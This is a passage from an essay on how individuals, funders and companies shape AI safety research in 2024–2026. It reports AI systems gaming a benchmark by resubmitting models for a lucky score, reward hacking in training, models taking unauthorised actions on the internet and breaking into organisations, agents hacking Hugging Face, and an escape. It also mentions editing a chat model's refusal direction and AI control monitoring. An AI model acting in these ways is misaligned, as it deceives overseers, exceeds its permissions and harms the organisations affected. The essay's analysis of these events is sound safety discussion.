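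Still, other researchers would probably have discovered steering. It needs only a downloadable model and simple arithmetic, and a researcher can see within minutes whether it worked. It has also become an ordinary tool. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request, and two years later automated researchers were using edits to that direction.

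### Agent foundations

The safety results most likely to be singletons are probably theoretical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, spent years on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Few people elsewhere worked on these problems, and companies had no immediate use for the answers.

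Its best-known result is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But a real reasoner that hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance. Garrabrant's team described an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time. It treats the probabilities as market prices and guarantees that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

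No other team is known to have found an equivalent algorithm, so logical induction counts as a singleton, like the Transformer. Logicians had been assigning probabilities to mathematical statements since at least the 1960s, so someone else might have found it eventually. But only a handful of people were looking for such an algorithm, while many well-funded teams were looking for better translation systems in 2017. It seems quite possible that logical induction would otherwise have been found ten years later.

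But a ten-year delay may have done little harm. Christiano argues that a lot of older alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF solves, and would be necessary only if learning from people took an impractical amount of data. His criticism doesn't apply directly to logical induction, because he doesn't mention agent foundations by name and logical induction isn't a way of learning human values. Still, nobody has shown that making a current model safer requires logical induction. MIRI itself shifted its focus to policy and public communication in 2024, and its agent foundations team left.

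Supporters can reply that the work will matter for much more capable systems, and that people recognise this kind of importance late. If they are right, MIRI's early work resembles the second row of the table, with a gain of many years. The lack of rivals can't settle the question, because we would expect it whether the problem was overlooked or wasn't worth solving.

### Automated safety researchers

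AI systems can now do some safety research, which could raise the rediscovery rate for part of the field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this ability on ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with harmful requests. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

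For each failure, a group of AI agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on several safety tests. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

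The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

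Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents could learn from every attempt, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top one would typically look 8 points better than it was. That is far too little to explain the gap on deception, but it could matter where the results were closer. The human participants also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

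At the study's figure of $4 an hour each, running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips they used for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours at $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

The agents also tended to find the same things. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used some form of preference training. Another company with similar agents and the same literature would probably find much the same methods within days, so the rediscovery rate for this kind of result is now very high. But the agents depended on that literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial survey in a single test on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%.

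The study's agents can take over the search for a training method once somebody has defined a failure and built good tests for it. This search used to take up a lot of researchers' time, and other teams are automating it too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from the same fellowship programme, had described an agent that fixes safety failures five months earlier. People still chose the study's ten failures and the tests for them. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test, and suggest training models to predict such failures. Until that works, the person who first notices a new kind of failure and finds a way to measure it will be much harder to replace than the people who then fix it.

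Automation is also riskier where nobody can easily check the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that even well-meaning agents could produce convincing safety research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. This cheating was fairly easy to spot because the task had clear tests. Without such tests, two companies could run the same kind of agent on the same literature and get the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

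## Who sets the direction of AI safety research

Automated researchers can look for ways to fix a known safety failure, but people still choose which failures to study, provide the money, staff, computing power and access to models, and decide what to do with the results, including whether a company uses them in real systems. A person can steer the field in any of these ways, but few people can do all of them. For example, an academic may pose a question that nobody will fund, or a donor may pay for a method that no company adopts.

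Dario Amodei once proposed safety problems for other researchers to study, and he can now decide how a company acts on their findings. In 2016, before he ran Anthropic, he co-wrote a list of five open problems in AI safety. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing its task. He could recommend the problem to other researchers, but he couldn't make a company act on it. He is now one of the people who build AI, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks depend heavily on their choices.

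Reward hacking has since become a practical problem for his company. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze its production training environments for about a month and withdrew more than 10% of them until staff had fixed them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Individual reviewers, as well as the chief executive, can therefore affect whether a company acts on a safety warning.

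### Where the money comes from

The largest funder of safety research outside the AI companies is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

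| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders together | about $30 million | about $60 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 70% to 56%, even though its spending nearly triples. The numbers for the other funders are rough estimates from public announcements. For example, Longview's 2026 figure is double what it had moved by June. Some money is counted twice because large funders give to smaller ones. The table leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams.

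Concentration of funding matters because it gives a good proposal fewer chances. If each funder wrongly rejected half of all good proposals, a single funder would leave half of them unfunded, while five funders judging independently would leave about 3%. Real funders know one another and share many assumptions, so having five helps less than this.

Individual grantmakers also have a lot of discretion. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. He is setting up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving says that it is short of staff time, and that the field has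 more promising projects than people to work on them.

Redwood Research, which is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, already had a strong record, so another grantmaker would probably have supported it. This is harder to say of a new group like Timaeus, which had no record. In August 2023, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave $143,000 to start Timaeus through Manifund, a platform that lets chosen individuals make grants. Timaeus later merged with Resolution. The first grant was less than 0.1% of the $160 million that followed, so four people with a small budget may have had a large effect. But Manifund chose this example while raising money, and Timaeus might have found another donor.

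An organisation with several backers depends less on any one of them. FAR.AI's supporters, for example, include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

Funders can set research questions as well as fund the work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited work on technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategy. Researchers who need a salary have a reason to fit their ideas to those topics.

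The UK AI Security Institute does the same with public money. Its Alignment Project began with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, partly through a contribution from OpenAI. The larger sum is under 4% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. Irving was the institute's chief scientist when the project began, so he helped set the research questions for a public fund before he received the largest private grant in the field.

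More of the field's funding may soon come from donors whose wealth comes from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reports that newly rich employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for causes to support. These donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. They may also be less willing to fund research that could lower the value of their shares, although nobody has shown this.

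### Agendas and mentors

Someone with no money of their own can still steer the field by writing a research agenda that others adopt. For example, Redwood Research helped establish *AI control*, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Redwood persuaded other researchers that this question was worth studying, though companies decide whether to use its methods.

Mentoring programmes spread such agendas. MATS, which Kidd helps to run, pairs people entering the field with established researchers for a few months. Anthropic's fellowship programme produced the studies of automated safety researchers. Mentors usually suggest the projects or at least approve them. If a mentor takes on eight new people twice a year and half of them stay with the subject, forty more researchers will be working on it after five years, which is a noticeable shift in a field this small.

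Without that mentor, most of the forty would probably have worked with someone else and studied something else. Mentors may therefore affect the direction of research more than the amount, like the star biologists whose deaths changed the direction of their subfields but hardly changed how much work those subfields produced.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead its Superalignment team, which would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

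The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover chips that OpenAI acquired later. If the company's total computing power had tripled every year, the promised share would have fallen from 20% to under 7% after one year and about 2% after two. Even so, Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got its 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike left that May. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

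Leike took his research agenda to Anthropic within weeks, but he could not take the chips OpenAI had promised. He was free to choose his research questions wherever he worked, but he depended on OpenAI's leaders for access to its computing power.

It is unclear whether another chief executive would have kept the promise. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, and for about three days the interim chief executive was Emmett Shear, who had said publicly that he favoured slowing AI development. Altman returned after more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated. Shear might have given the team more chips, but he would still have needed those chips for ChatGPT's users, and the staff's threat shows that a new leader could have done little without their support.

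### The dispute over interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, studies what happens inside AI models. In March 2025 it reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a method of separating a model's activations into many features. Sparse autoencoders did worse at spotting harmful requests than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, and the team cut back its work on them. That December it announced a more general change, which it called pragmatic interpretability. It would start from a specific safety problem, choose a task on which it could measure progress, and try simple methods first. It would no longer aim for a nearly complete account of how a model works.

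Some researchers disagreed with the new direction, including Leo Gao at OpenAI, who soon argued for continuing to aim at a full understanding of models. Others worried that researchers across the field were waiting for a few leaders to tell them what to work on. In one online discussion, a participant compared this to the great man theory of history, which they said sociologists had mostly rejected. Another replied that sociologists had rejected only the claim that great individuals cause nearly all large changes, not the claim that they can cause some. One suggestion was that many famous people are credited with changes that were coming anyway and whose supporters needed somebody to rally around.

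That last description may partly fit Nanda. The results on sparse autoencoders didn't depend on special access, and other teams were also reporting problems with the method, so even without him many researchers would probably have lost interest in it. The wider change looks less inevitable. Gao knew about the same results and came to a different conclusion, so a different leader at DeepMind could reasonably have kept the old aim. Nanda has also mentored dozens of new researchers, so his change of mind could affect the questions they choose as well as his own team's.

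### Anthropic moves its engineers

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move began in April, before the summer's hacking incidents (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams could return to their old work once they met set criteria, and most had returned by early summer.

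Only a company's own leaders can reassign people on this scale. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, says that many of them need large efforts across the company. An outside researcher could have shown that the defences were weak, but couldn't have stopped work on new products to fix them.

Much of this work would have appealed to a chief executive with no interest in AI safety, because it protects the company's most valuable property from theft. But one who cared more about the next product might have moved fewer engineers to it, perhaps 30 instead of 150.

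The decision also shows that moving people doesn't guarantee that they will work on the right problem. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where its models broke into real organisations. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the first of these incidents happened in April and Anthropic didn't notice for about three months. It started checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure changed what Anthropic looked for, which Anthropic's own large security programme had not done.

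Anthropic moved more people that autumn. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring over 100 more, including senior technical leaders. The company gives up more by moving these people than by reassigning product engineers, since they could otherwise be making the next model more capable.

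### Staff acting together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives signed it. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Sutskever, who by then ran his own company.

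The companies responded quickly. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to slow AI's progress, and that it hoped to help develop ways of doing so under US government leadership. This endorsement committed OpenAI to nothing immediate. A month later Anthropic went a little further and called for a verifiable way of coordinating the pace "as soon as possible". On 12 September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

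It is hard to say how much the employees' statement contributed to this. They published it a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and the hack itself had shaken the executives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He paused some training because of it and later said that companies might have to slow down, which he might well have said without the employees' statement.

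No single signer was essential, since the statement would have had about the same effect with 1,323 names. The organisers mattered more, but somebody else could have organised a similar statement after the hack. Staff already knew how to act together, since nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter about military uses of AI earlier in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The senior signers were harder to replace, because an executive who signs can also change what the company does.

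An employee who resigns alone has less leverage, because the company can hire someone else for the same job. Such a resignation has an effect mostly through publicity. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns*.

Staff seem to have had more direct influence on a release. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Many executives would have hesitated to release a model known for unauthorised behaviour two months after a public hacking scandal, but they could act only because researchers had found the problem and were willing to speak up. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models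 are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported from more than two dozen sources that some employees still feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

### What governments control

Governments can pay for research, test models and demand answers, but in 2026 they still left most decisions about training and release to the companies. The UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The findings gave Anthropic a reason to change course but did not legally require it to. The accord the companies signed at the White House in September was also voluntary.

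Governments can also punish AI companies for being cautious. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", TechRadar reports.

Amodei's November essay proposes giving regulators more control. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Congress would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A legal requirement would partly answer this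 objection, because it would bind Amodei's successors and rivals whatever they thought about safety.

### How much room competition leaves

The structural objection to all of these cases is that a leader who slows down loses to one who doesn't. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down.

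Anthropic's change to its rules supports this argument. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. If a company founded to be more careful than its rivals wouldn't keep a promise to pause regardless of what they did, less cautious leaders are unlikely to make one.

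But in the example, a company loses only one unit by slowing down alone. A leader who thinks the reduction in risk is worth 1.5 units will slow down even if the other company races. Leaders can differ in how much they are willing to lose to competitors for the sake of caution. A law that fined a racing company 2 units would make slowing down the better choice for both companies, and it would then matter much less who was in charge.

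Both companies slowed some of their work later in 2026. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had earlier seen no immediate need for a pause as long as it followed its own guardrails. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back the general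 release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the November delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month, and it released updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The essay still argues that Anthropic moved something, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. The announcement didn't deter investors, since the shares rose 15.9% that day, although index fund purchases may explain part of the rise.

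A six-week delay could lose a company nearly half of a three-month lead, but it would only slightly change the overall pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks of that year, the company would still have made about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

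These pauses don't refute the structural argument. Anthropic was at or near the front when it announced its delay, so its behaviour is compatible with the weaker promise it made in February. A long pause by a company that was behind would be much better evidence that leaders can resist competition. OpenAI's pause is slightly better evidence because it had no comfortable lead, but after the July hack and another escape in September, a different chief executive might have felt forced to do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

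Amodei thinks competition can also work in favour of safety. When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a leader can influence safety work at companies they don't control. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job. He also objects that when Anthropic races to stay ahead, it pushes its rivals to build more capable models as well as to copy its safety practices.

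Company leaders could soon have even more influence over which questions others can study. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and use them only internally. This might prevent some misuse, although an Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". It would also deny most outside researchers access to the systems they most need to examine. Coefficient Giving could fund many more of these researchers, but they would still need a company's permission to run experiments on its best model.
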